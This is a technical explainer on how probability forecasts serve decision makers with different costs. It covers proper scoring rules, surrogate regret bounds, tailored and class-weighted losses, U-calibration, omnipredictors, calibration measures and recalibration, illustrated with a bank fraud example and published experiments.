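A low squared error means low costs on average over all cost ratios, but a bank usually has one cost ratio at a time. If it had known its costs from the start, it could have trained a model for them. Training on squared error and choosing the threshold later is just as good if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, and nearly as good if its forecasts come close to those probabilities. If the model can't represent them, training for the known costs can do better.

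Cost-weighted error is hard to minimise directly, even when the costs are known. At a given c, it changes only when some forecast crosses c, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged, and an algorithm that improves a model in small steps can't tell which way to adjust it. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) points out that minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Developers who know their costs therefore use a smoother loss too, so the practical choice is mostly between one smooth loss and another. They can multiply the loss on each positive case by the cost of a miss and the loss on each negative case by the cost of a false alarm (class weighting), or use a tailored loss with most of its weight near their own c.

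### When the model can represent the true probabilities

A flexible enough model with plenty of data learns q = p under any strictly proper rule, so squared error, log loss and a strictly proper tailored loss all produce the same forecasts. The bank can therefore set or change its threshold after training and do as well as if it had trained on the true costs. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Proper Losses*, conclude that proper losses can substitute for all cost-weighted errors, not only the error rate.

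Training for a single c gives less information about risk. A model that minimises the cost-weighted error at c = 0.1 only has to put each payment on the right side of 0.1, so it may forecast 0.2 both for payments with a 15% risk and for payments with a 90% risk. If a clumsier identity check then raises c to 0.2, the bank has to train again.

Class weighting keeps more of the information. With weight w₁ on positive cases and w₀ on negative ones, the output r that minimises the expected weighted log loss for a group with true probability p is

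r = w₁p / [w₁p + w₀(1 − p)].

If the weights are the costs, w₁ = 1 − c and w₀ = c, then r is at least one half exactly when (1 − c)p ≥ c(1 − p), or p ≥ c, so the default threshold of 0.5 is correct. With the bank's costs of 0.9 and 0.1, a payment with a 10% risk gets an output of 0.5 and one with a 30% risk gets 0.79. These outputs are no longer probabilities of fraud, but anyone who knows the weights can convert them back. With a fully flexible model and unlimited data, weighting the classes leads to the same decisions as training without weights and applying the threshold c to the predicted probabilities.

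### How much slightly wrong forecasts can cost

Real forecasts are never exactly right. As the earlier sections showed, the excess cost of one case is |p − c| when c lies between p and q, and zero otherwise. (Acting costs c(1 − p) on average and not acting costs (1 − c)p, and these differ by |p − c|.)

If c lies between p and q, then |p − c| ≤ |p − q|. The average excess cost at any c is therefore at most the average of |p − q|, which is at most the root mean square error of the forecasts, measured against the true probabilities.

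If the root mean square error is 0.05, the excess cost is at most 0.05 at every c, in units where the two costs add up to 1. For the bank, whose costs add up to $200, that is at most $10 per payment. The excess reaches $10 if, for example, every payment has a 15% risk of fraud and the model forecasts just under 10% for all of them. The bank then approves them at an expected cost of $27 each, when blocking would have cost $17.

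The excess cost averaged over all c is half the mean squared error, 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, or 25 cents per payment, which is one-fortieth of the worst case. A forecast that is off by 0.05 leads to a wrong action for 5% of the possible values of c, and the average excess cost among those is 0.025. So a model with a small squared error can do poorly at a particular c, but not at many values of c.

A limit of $10 on the excess cost per payment is no use to the bank in the example with 20 frauds per 1,000 payments, which would lose only $3.60 per payment by approving everything. The limit is much lower if few payments have a risk near the bank's 10% threshold. Suppose that no forecast is off by more than 0.05 and that 2% of payments have a true risk between 5% and 15%. The bank can make the wrong decision only on those 2%, and each wrong decision adds at most $10 to its expected cost, so its excess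 cost averages at most 0.02 × $10 = $0.20 per payment.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If 99% of the forecasts are exact and 1% are off by 0.5, the root mean square error is again 0.05, but the average of |p − q| is only 0.005, so the bank's excess cost is at most $1 per payment.

(Nobody can read a root mean square error of 0.05 off a test set, because the measured squared error also contains p(1 − p). But that part is the same for every model on the same cases, so if one model's mean squared error is 0.001 lower than another's, its mean squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.001 lower too, apart from sampling noise.)

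No method can do better than acting on p, so these limits also cap what the bank could have saved by training on its true costs.

### Bounds for other losses

Statisticians call results of this kind surrogate regret bounds. Regret is the excess over the best achievable loss, and a surrogate is a loss minimised in place of the one that matters. Bartlett and colleagues worked out the best possible bound of this type for equal costs and a wide range of surrogates. For squared error, the excess error rate is at most the square root of the excess surrogate loss. They code the outcomes as −1 and 1, which makes squared errors four times as large as coding them as 0 and 1, so a root mean square error of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale allows an excess error rate of up to 0.10. The error rate is twice the cost-weighted error at c = ½, so the excess cost-weighted error is at most 0.05, as before.

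They also proved a tighter bound for problems in which few cases have a true probability near one half. The idea carries over to any threshold. If no case has a true probability within a distance m of c, then a wrong decision requires |p − q| to be at least |p − c|, which is at least m. It follows that

|p − c| ≤ (p − q)²/m

for every wrong decision. With m = 0.2 and a root mean square error of 0.05, the excess cost is at most 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125 instead of 0.05. Halving the forecast errors then cuts this limit to a quarter, while the general limit only halves.

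Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended the work to unequal costs. For proper scoring rules the argument is short. The excess loss of one case adds up |p − t|·w(t) over every cost ratio t between p and q. If c lies between them, that sum includes the stretch from p to c. If the weight is at least k everywhere on that stretch, the stretch alone contributes at least k(p − c)²/2. So

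excess cost at c ≤ √(2 × excess loss / k).

Buja and colleagues derive this bound for any c and any proper rule with a smooth weight function. For squared error, k is 2, so the bound is again the root mean square error. For log loss, the weight 1/[t(1 − t)] is at least 4, so the excess cost is at most the square root of half the excess log loss.

Reid and Williamson give the exact limit on excess cost for each c, which depends on how the loss weights different thresholds. For a case's excess cost to reach 0.05, its excess log loss must be at least 0.0050 at c = ½ and at least 0.0122 at c = 0.1. The same excess log loss therefore puts a tighter limit on excess cost for a bank with a low threshold than for a user with equal costs. For the same excess cost of 0.05, the excess squared error must be at least 0.0025 at either threshold.

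A single proper scoring rule gives a bound for every cost ratio, whereas the hinge loss behind support vector machines (classifiers that look for a dividing line with a wide gap on either side) needs a new version for each set of costs. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) names this difference as a potential advantage of proper rules, which don't require the costs until someone converts the forecast into a decision.

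### When the model has the wrong form

The bounds limit the damage from forecasts that are nearly right, but a misspecified model's forecasts may be far off no matter how much data it is trained on. For example, logistic regression adds up the effects of the features, so it cannot represent a risk that rises only when two features occur together. The weight function of the training loss affects where such a model's errors fall.

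Buja and colleagues express the price as an inequality. Pick any single set of forecasts that the model can produce. Its loss under a proper rule is the weighted sum of its cost-weighted errors over all c. At each c, the cost-weighted error is at least as high as the lowest one that a model of this form could reach if it had to serve only that c. Therefore

lowest loss of one fit for all c ≥ weighted sum over c of the lowest cost-weighted errors, each with its own fit.

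The two sides are equal only if a single fit is best at almost every c with positive weight, which happens, for example, when the model can represent the true probabilities.

A developer could in principle train a separate model for each c. John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny's "probing" method, from 2005, does something similar to estimate probabilities. It trains classifiers for many cost ratios and uses the point where their answers switch as the forecast. Reid and Williamson relate it to the identity from the previous section, since the excess squared error is twice the average excess cost over c. For most developers, though, keeping dozens of models consistent with one another is a lot of work to avoid a compromise.

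Some of the damage from training too simple a model on squared error is easy to repair. Suppose that a bank sorts payments into three equally large groups by the number of failed PIN attempts (none, one or two), and that the true fraud risks are 10%, 10% and 70%. If the model must be a straight line in the number of attempts, training on squared error gives forecasts of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. At c = 0.2 (a false alarm costs $45 and a miss $180), the bank blocks the middle group because 0.3 is above 0.2. This costs $40.50 a payment on average, when approving would have cost $18. The bank can fix this without a new model by comparing the forecasts with the observed frequencies and replacing 0.3 with 0.1, or by blocking only at forecasts above 0.45. Both fixes work because the line doesn't rank a safer group above a riskier one.

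The main difficulty comes when the model ranks the points in the wrong order. David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti built an artificial example of this in 2003, and Buja and colleagues recreated it with 4,000 simulated points. Each point has two features, x₁ and x₂, spread evenly over a square. The true probability depends only on the point's direction from the origin, which is at one corner of the square. It rises from 0 along the x₁ axis to ½ on the diagonal and 1 along the x₂ axis. Plotted as a height above the square, it looks like a spiral staircase.

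For every c, the true boundary between acting and not acting is a straight line from the corner, at 27 degrees for c = 0.3 and 45 degrees for c = 0.5. Logistic regression also has straight boundaries, but for any one fit the boundaries at different thresholds are all parallel. Because the two classes mirror each other, the fitted boundaries are roughly parallel to the diagonal, which is the correct angle only at c = 0.5.

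Moving the threshold cannot correct this. A point at (0.2, 0.1) has a true probability of 0.30, and one at (0.95, 0.7) has 0.40. The logistic forecast depends almost entirely on x₂ − x₁, which is −0.1 for the first point and −0.25 for the second, so the second point gets the lower forecast even though its true probability is higher. A user with c = 0.35 should act on the second point and not on the first, but no threshold on these forecasts does this.

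A tailored loss can help. Buja and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model with weights centred on c = 0.3, and its boundary was close to the true one. That model would be a bad choice for a user with c = 0.7, whose boundary rises at 63 degrees.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates the two kinds of error. Recalibration corrects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, as in the example with PIN attempts. It doesn't correct the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. On the staircase, points with the same forecast can have quite different risks, and recalibration gives them all the same new forecast. Adding the angle as an input would remove this loss, and one model could then serve every c.

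### The Pima diabetes experiment

Buja and colleagues also looked for this effect in a well-known set of health records of Pima women from Arizona, some of whom had diabetes. Removing records with impossible zeros left 724 cases. With only the two strongest predictors, blood glucose and body mass index, the fitted boundary for c = 0.1 was clearly not parallel to those for 0.5 and 0.9, which suggests a mild version of the staircase.

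They then used all the predictors and made 400 random splits of the data, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing. On 200 of the splits they fitted ordinary logistic regression. On the other 200 they fitted the same linear model with a loss whose weights were centred on 0.9. They compared the cost-weighted errors on the test cases at four values of c, and shuffled the results between the two methods to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

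| Cost ratio c | Tailored loss compared with log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Slightly worse |
| 0.80 | No clear difference |
| 0.90 | Borderline improvement |
| 0.95 | Clear improvement |

The gain is real for these data, but small. At c = 0.95 a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the reverse of most medical screening. About 35% of the women had diabetes, so flagging nobody costs only 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 per person. Most of the test costs at that c lay between 0.015 and 0.03, so neither model could do much better than that. All 400 splits also reuse the same 724 people, so the shuffling test can't show that the gain would carry over to other patients.

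Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help mainly with simple models such as linear ones, because a flexible model has less bias to correct. In tests on online ad auctions, tailoring also gave only a small gain.

### What tailoring costs

A model trained on a loss with its weight near one threshold learns mostly from the cases with forecasts near that threshold. In logistic regression, how far a case moves the fit depends on the weight function at its current forecast. Under log loss, a payment with a forecast of 1% counts about a ninth as much in each update as one with a forecast of 10%. Under a tailored loss centred on 10%, with most of its weight between 4% and 16%, the payment at 1% counts less than a millionth as much as the one at 10%. If 2% of 100,000 payments have forecasts in that range, the model effectively learns from about 2,000 payments. That is enough for a model with ten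 features but may be far too few for one with thousands.

This weighting can also keep training from correcting mistakes. Suppose the bank lost $180 on a fraud that the model had forecast at 1%. That fraud barely affects the fit, because raising its forecast to 2% would not change the decision. The result can then depend on where training starts, because a narrow loss is not convex, and without convexity the algorithm can settle at a minimum that is not the lowest.

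Buja and colleagues find that the fits are fairly stable when the model's forecasts are less extreme than the true probabilities, that is, too high below c and too low above it. Overfitting produces the opposite pattern. They suggest shrinking all the coefficients except the constant term and using cross-validation (testing each option on data held out from training) to choose how narrow to make the weights. Broader weights also help when the developer is unsure of c. If c is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2, weights spread over that range are safer than weights concentrated at 0.1.

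Their experiments with decision trees also show a tradeoff, here between accuracy and readability. Ordinary trees often choose their splits by the Gini index, which comes from squared error. Such a tree misclassified 22% of the Pima cases, while a tree tailored to high probabilities misclassified 25%. The tailored tree was much easier to read because it separated the riskiest groups one at a time, starting with patients whose glucose reading was above 166, 86% of whom had diabetes.

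### Experiments with neural networks and rare classes

Elkan suspected in 2001 that using costs in training would make little difference compared with applying them to the decision. Most of the newer evidence supports this, and some of it supports a stronger claim.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained neural networks to recognise diseases on chest X-rays and objects in photographs. In most of the tests, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They trained some networks on log loss with these weights and others on ordinary log loss. They then applied the weights to the second group's forecasts, using the formula for r from the start of this section, extended to several classes. They ran everything five times and judged both methods by the weighted loss, which the weighted networks had been trained to minimise.

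| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Value of decisions, weights in training | Value of decisions, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
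| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

A lower loss and a higher decision value are better. Applying the weights after training always gave a lower average loss than weighted training. Except for infiltration, even the worst run with weights applied afterwards had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The differences in decision value were smaller, and for two diseases there was none on average. But the weights did have to be applied at some point: unweighted networks with unadjusted forecasts did significantly worse on the weighted loss than weighted ones.

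This result is surprising at first, because weighted training should do best on the loss it minimizes. Adding log 99 to the network's score for pneumonia, just before the scores become probabilities, turns an unweighted network into the adjusted one, so weighted training could have produced the same network but didn't. The advantage must come from how training proceeds with limited data, not from where the lowest loss lies.

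Autor and colleagues explain it by how little a heavily weighted loss rewards most of the learning. With two classes and weights of 99 to 1, the best output is 0.92 for a case with a 10% risk and 0.99 for one with a 50% risk. Learning to tell these cases apart hardly lowers the loss, so the network gets only a weak signal to do it. The weight function shows the same thing. Once we convert the outputs back to probabilities, class-weighted log loss is a proper scoring rule with weights proportional to

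1 / {c(1 − c)·[w₁c + w₀(1 − c)]}.

Weights of 99 to 1 reduce the emphasis that ordinary log loss puts on c = 0.5, relative to c = 0.01, by a factor of 25. That suits a doctor who acts at 1%, since they would treat a patient at 10% risk and a patient at 50% alike. But features that separate 10% from 50% may also help to separate 0.5% from 2%, and the network learns them more slowly with the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues add that the weighted loss gives a stronger signal at extreme probabilities, so it could still do better where the early learning is very easy.

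They use extreme weights and study cases with many classes. For two classes, they cite a 2022 comparison by Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues, which found that using the costs in the decision matters more than whether they are applied during training or classification.

In some applications each case has its own cost, as when payments differ in size. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested several ways of using such costs in training, including weighting the loss and sampling costly cases more often. None of them consistently lowered the final cost compared with ordinary log loss on the real datasets, and cost-aware training clearly helped only on a synthetic one. Retraining the whole network, instead of only a final layer on fixed features, reduced costs much more than any cost-sensitive method did with fixed features. This fits the staircase example, where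 better features would have removed the need for tailoring.

Developers face a similar choice when one class is rare. When only one case in a hundred is positive, they often give positive cases more weight or create artificial ones, and many leave the threshold at 0.5. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared these remedies on 45 tasks with four kinds of model, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. Choosing a better threshold on held-out data raised F1 by 0.059 on average. For the three kinds of model that accept class weights, changing the threshold alone raised F1 by about 0.067, and changing it and adding class weights raised F1 by about 0.055.

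Creating artificial positive cases did a little better overall, with a gain of 0.076 including a tuned threshold. Most of the advantage came from the small neural networks, which gained 0.170, compared with 0.035 from a new threshold alone. So changing the training data can help a model that learns poorly from few positive cases. Artificial cases added nothing for logistic regression, which gained 0.005, compared with 0.044 from the threshold alone.

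These figures are weaker evidence about costs than they seem. F1 does not correspond to a fixed cost ratio, because the threshold that maximises it depends on how good the model is. That threshold is at or below 0.5 even when the probabilities are perfect. This may be why Musayev found that a model's calibration error did not predict how much it gained from a new threshold. In addition, 30 of the 45 tasks were synthetic.

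The study's main warning is against relying on one dataset. On a popular set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, a new threshold did not improve a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and class weights made it worse. Across the 45 tasks, however, random forests gained more from a new threshold than any other kind of model, 0.101 on average. The evidence for Buja and colleagues' gain from tailoring at c = 0.95 also comes from a single real dataset.

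## Can one set of probabilities serve every decision maker at once?

Forecasts close to the true probabilities serve everyone, because no user's excess cost can be larger than the forecasts' root mean square error from those probabilities. But developers cannot observe the true probabilities. They measure squared error on past cases, which averages over cost ratios, so it can be low even when a particular user would have done better to ignore the forecasts.

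### Two forecasters with the same squared error

Suppose it rains on 40 of 80 days. A steady forecaster announces 50% every day. A bold forecaster announces either 0% or 100% and is right on 30 of the wet days and 30 of the dry ones. The steady forecaster's squared error is 0.25 every day. The bold forecaster's is 1 on the 20 days when the forecast is wrong and 0 on the other 60, so it also averages 0.25.

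Suppose market stallholders use these forecasts to decide whether to cover their stalls. An unneeded cover costs $100c, and a soaked stall costs $100(1 − c). The last column adds a better all-or-nothing forecaster, who is right on 32 of the wet days and 32 of the dry ones and has a squared error of 0.20.

| Cost ratio c | Steady (0.25) | Bold, right on 60 days (0.25) | Bold, right on 64 days (0.20) |
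|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $400 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 0.25 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 0.9 | $400 | $1,000 | $800 |

At c = 0.1, a stallholder who trusts the steady forecaster covers the stall every day and pays $400 for 40 unneeded covers. With the first bold forecaster, the stallholder pays $100 for ten unneeded covers and loses $900 on the ten days the stall gets soaked. Averaged over all c, the cost is $1,000 with either forecaster, because their squared errors are equal.

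The last column is more worrying, since that forecaster beats the steady one on squared error and still doubles the costs of the stallholder with c = 0.1. The column follows an example from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), which also proves that choosing a different score does not help. For any bounded proper scoring rule, some forecaster ties with the base rate on that rule and falls far behind it on another.

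The proof starts with a forecaster who announces only probabilities of 0 or 1 and is wrong just often enough to have the same loss as one who always announces the base rate. It then shifts the scoring rule's weight from the middle to two cost ratios, one near 0 and one near 1. The first forecaster's loss stays the same, but the loss from announcing the base rate falls almost to zero, because a user with such lopsided costs can always act, or never act, with almost no loss.

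### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore set the stronger goal that no user should do much worse by following the forecasts than by following the base rate. They study a game of T rounds in which an adversary first fixes all the outcomes, in any pattern. In each round the forecaster, who has seen only the past, announces a probability. A user takes the action that would be best if that probability were true and receives a payoff between −1 and 1. The forecaster never learns the payoffs.

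The user's regret is the total payoff from acting on the base rate in every round, minus the total payoff actually received. The previous section measured regret against the true probabilities, but here there may be none, since the adversary can choose the outcomes freely. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user with payoffs in this range.

It is also the worst regret under any proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1. The payoff a user gets from acting on a forecast depends on the forecast and the outcome, so it is a scoring rule. That rule is proper because no forecast has a higher expected payoff than the true probability. The payoffs need limits because multiplying them by a thousand would also multiply the regret by a thousand. These limits exclude log loss, which can be infinite.

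The mixture theorem lets Kleinberg and colleagues check only "V-shaped" rules, one for each threshold v, instead of every bounded proper rule. Under such a rule, an honest forecast p has an expected loss of −|p − v|, which plots as an upside-down V with its point at v. Apart from a term that no forecast can change, the rule's expected loss is twice the cost-weighted error at c = v. Every bounded proper rule is a weighted sum of V-shaped rules with a total weight of at most 2, so its regret is at most twice that of the worst V-shaped rule. A bound on regret for everyone who chooses between two actions therefore also holds, up to a factor of two, for someone who chooses between an umbrella, a raincoat and staying at home.

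On a past record, the regret at each c takes only two counts. A user whose c is below the base rate would otherwise always act, so their regret is

(1 − c) × misses − c × false alarms avoided.

For the first bold forecaster at c = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, or $600, which is the difference between $1,000 and $400 in the table.

Good calibration keeps every user's regret low, since regret is at most four times the calibration error (the total gap between forecasts and observed frequencies). But regret can be low without good calibration. Suppose that it rains throughout the first half of a long period and never in the second, and that the forecaster announces the share of wet days so far. In the second half the forecasts fall from 100% to 50%, and the calibration error averages about 0.35 a day over the whole period. Yet no user does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%, the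 base rate. A user with c = 0.7, for instance, has false alarms on 21% of days, at an average cost of 0.15 a day over the whole period. With the base rate, the same user never acts and has misses on half the days at 0.3 each, which also averages 0.15 a day.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm reaches the weaker goal by drawing each forecast at random around the average outcome so far, with a spread that narrows as the record grows. In a game of 100 rounds with rain on 15 of the first 50 days, the forecast for day 51 has only a 46% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.4. The algorithm sets the spread so that every user choosing between two actions acts with the same probabilities as under Hedge, a standard algorithm that favours actions with good past payoffs and normally needs those payoffs as input. The randomness is necessary because, if the forecasts were predictable, the adversary could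 make it dry whenever the forecast was 0.5 or more and wet otherwise.

With this algorithm, the worst user's expected regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best possible rate even for one user with known payoffs. For ordinary calibration, the worst-case error of any method grows at least as fast as T^0.528, and the best methods known in 2023 guaranteed growth no faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, these three rates give 100, 129 and 464 for 10,000 rounds.

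The algorithm assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from and takes almost no computation, but it does only about as well as always forecasting the base rate. Its forecasts use no information about the day or the individual payment. A bank that followed them would do about as well as it would by blocking every payment or approving every payment, whichever is cheaper.

### Omnipredictors

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) sets a more demanding benchmark, a class of rules that do use the features of each case. In one example, a test for an infectious disease, the same probability of infection might inform whether someone may go for a stroll and whether they may work in a nursing home, and future treatments may bring costs that nobody can foresee.

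Take a set of losses and a class of simple rules. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for them if, for every loss in the set, there is a function k such that

expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected loss of any rule in the class + δ,

where x stands for the features of a case and δ is a small tolerance. The function k turns the forecast into an action. It depends on the loss but not on the data, and in their construction it is essentially the best action if the forecast were true. For a user with two costs, that means comparing the forecast with c.

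The true probabilities meet this definition with δ = 0, but in general they cannot be learned from data. Matching a limited class of rules is feasible. In the staircase example from the previous section, each user's best boundary was a different straight line, and no single logistic regression could provide all of them. An omnipredictor for linear rules would have to match each user's best linear rule, so it cannot be linear itself.

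Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors using multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair to many overlapping groups of people. In Gopalan and colleagues' version, the algorithm divides the cases into groups and forecasts the average outcome in each. Within each group, no rule in the class may have more than a tiny covariance with the outcome, so once we know the forecast, each rule adds little to the prediction.

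Logistic regression fails this test on the staircase. It gives nearly the same forecast to all points with x₂ − x₁ = −0.1, but their true probability rises from 0.30 at (0.2, 0.1) to 0.47 at (1, 0.9), so x₁ still predicts the outcome among them. The algorithm would keep splitting such a group until no rule in the class helped predict the outcome.

The three-step proof that this is enough starts with one group, whose average outcome is p, and any competing rule that assigns an action to each case.

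1. Replace the rule's actions on the positive cases by their average, and do the same for the negative cases. If the loss is convex in the action, this cannot raise the expected loss.
2. The rule has almost no covariance with the outcome, so the two averages are nearly equal. If the loss changes only gradually with the action, treating them as one action costs little.
3. The best single action for the whole group is the best response to p, and p is the group's forecast. The user who trusts the forecast is already taking that action.

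The first two steps need the assumptions about the loss, which hold for squared error, log loss, and cost-weighted error when the action can be any number between 0 and 1. The construction also needs a "weak learner", a procedure that finds a rule slightly better than chance whenever the class contains a rule clearly better than chance.

The guarantee covers the rules in the class and weighted sums of them, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it can fail for cutoffs on those rules. For example, if the class contains a fraud score, the omnipredictor may do worse than the policy "block when the score is above 700". To extend the guarantee to such policies, a developer has to add them to the class and find a weak learner for them.

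Later work has made the method less demanding. According to *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023), Globus-Harris and colleagues simplified the training algorithm to repeated squared-error regressions over the class. Earlier algorithms for data that arrive one case at a time were efficient only for small, finite classes. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) describes a weaker condition that other researchers have used. It requires ordinary calibration and errors that are unrelated to each rule over all cases combined, rather than within each group.

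The need for data is another constraint. Okoroafor and colleagues' 2025 omnipredictors need as few cases as possible, but they are randomised, so two identical payments could get different forecasts. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) examines whether this randomness is necessary.

### What trusting miscalibrated forecasts can cost

A developer may want to know how much any user could lose by taking a model's forecasts at face value. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecasts and the frequencies observed at each forecast. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed the calibration decision loss instead. It is the most a user could gain, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, if every forecast were replaced by its observed frequency.

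In their example, half the forecasts are 40%, and it rains on 20% of those days. The other half are 60%, and it rains on 80% of those days. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but a user with c = 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of one half as the true frequency. A stallholder with c = 0.4 loses an average of $20 on each day with a 40% forecast, because covering up costs $32 on average and leaving the stall open would cost $12.

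The calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error and at least its square. It can be much smaller than the expected calibration error when errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose that 10,000 forecasts are divided evenly among 100 values, and the observed frequency at each value differs from the forecast by 0.1. The expected calibration error is then 0.1. But a two-action user loses only from forecasts within 0.1 of their threshold, and loses at most about 0.01 per case when the two misclassification costs add up to 1.

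Hu and Wu used this to design a forecasting algorithm for the same kind of game. Its expected calibration decision loss per round shrinks at a rate of log T/√T over T rounds, which is faster than any method can reduce expected calibration error.

The measure is stricter than U-calibration. A forecaster who announces 25% on every dry day and 75% on every wet day has no U-calibration error. But a stallholder with c = 0.2 covers up every day, just as they would if they knew only the base rate, and wastes $20 on each dry day. A stallholder who noticed that 25% always meant a dry day could avoid all of that cost.

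Nobody can reliably estimate the calibration decision loss from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, no two forecasts are exactly equal, so the observed frequency at each one is a single outcome, 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies cuts the squared error from at least 1/9 to zero. The measured loss is therefore large even though the true loss is zero, and more data do not help.

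In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by limiting which corrections count. A finite sample is enough if a correction may never reverse the order of two forecasts, but no sample is large enough if it may be any gradual function of the forecast. They also show that some common recalibration methods, which the next section covers, produce one correction that does nearly as well as the best order-preserving one under every bounded proper rule. Their measure can miss some of the harm when, for example, 40% forecasts come true less often than 30% forecasts.

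Bairaktari and colleagues instead have each user round the forecast up or down at random to a coarse grid and act on the rounded value. Many cases then share each value, so one can measure how often the outcome occurs at each. A user who acts this way can gain at most four times the new measure by switching actions afterwards.

The error in estimating this measure from T cases shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with T^(−1/3) for the best earlier measures with a similar guarantee. The logarithms could cancel that advantage in small samples, but in the reported experiments the new measure's estimates varied least in most settings. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample and covers only the cost of miscalibration.

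### Why expected calibration error cannot rank models

A bound on the harm to users doesn't always show which of two models is better for them. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* formalises this by defining a metric as decision-aligned if, for some fixed weighting of users, it always ranks forecasts in the same order as the users' weighted average cost, including ties. Squared error, log loss and accuracy are all decision-aligned for users with costs c and 1 − c, with the weights given earlier. Expected calibration error is not decision-aligned under any weighting.

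The reason is that these users' costs add up case by case. Whether changing one forecast helps them doesn't depend on the forecasts for other cases, but whether it reduces expected calibration error can. Suppose there is one wet day and one dry day, and the wet day's forecast is raised from 50% to 90%. No user is worse off, and some are better off. If the dry day's forecast is 0%, the expected calibration error falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If it is 50%, the error rises from 0 to 0.30, because the two 50% forecasts were perfectly calibrated together.

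The result is consistent with Hu and Wu's bound, because a small expected calibration error limits what users lose by trusting the forecasts but doesn't show that the forecasts are useful. The result also doesn't cover users whose costs don't add up case by case, such as a bank whose staff can review only the 50 riskiest payments. The paper proves that none of the usual metrics, including squared error and log loss, is decision-aligned for selections of this kind.

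The paper also tests metrics on a harder problem, in which a wind farm operator sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when the forecast is certain enough. It compares each metric's ranking of the models with their ranking by payoff, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The median agreement was −0.24 for expected calibration error, −0.16 for log loss and 0.09 for squared error. Two metrics built from explicit assumptions about users' decisions had the highest median, 0.16. Their advantage is small, given that results for both ranged from below −0.1 to about 0.4 across repeated tests.

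## How is the threshold chosen once the costs are known?

The rule "act when p ≥ c" applies to true probabilities, so developers usually correct the model's forecasts before using it:

1. Train the model on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error.
2. Compare its forecasts with the observed frequencies on held-out cases. (Training cases won't do, because a model usually fits them better than it fits new ones.)
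3. If the two disagree, fit a correction that turns each forecast into the frequency observed at that forecast. This is recalibration.
4. Act on every case whose corrected forecast is at least c.

Only the last step uses the costs.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

Suppose the bank loses $20 on a false alarm and $180 on a miss, so c is 0.1, and its model gives these forecasts for 10,000 held-out payments.

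| Forecast | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent | Cost of blocking them all | Cost of approving them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | $179,100 | $8,100 |
| 10% | 600 | 24 | 4% | $11,520 | $4,320 |
| 30% | 300 | 36 | 12% | $5,280 | $6,480 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | $1,200 | $7,200 |

If the bank uses the forecasts as they are, it blocks every payment forecast at 10% or more and loses $26,100, exactly what it would have lost by approving every payment without the model. If it replaces each forecast with the share of payments given that forecast that turned out to be fraudulent, it approves the payments forecast at 10% and loses $18,900.

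All four forecasts are too high, but only the 10% forecast leads to a different decision than its observed frequency would. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* shows that the formula for excess cost also gives the cost of miscalibration when the observed frequency replaces the true probability. Here that cost is $200 × 0.06 = $12 for each payment with a 10% forecast, or $7,200 in all.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a smooth curve with two parameters. For a model that already outputs probabilities, the corrected forecast q′ satisfies

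log[q′/(1 − q′)] = a + b·log[q/(1 − q)],

with a and b chosen to minimise log loss on the held-out cases. The values a = −1 and b = 1 fit the bank's table fairly well: they turn 10% into 3.9% and 30% into 13.6%. The bank could also leave the forecasts alone and solve the equation for the q at which q′ equals 0.1. That gives a cutoff of 0.23 on the original forecasts.

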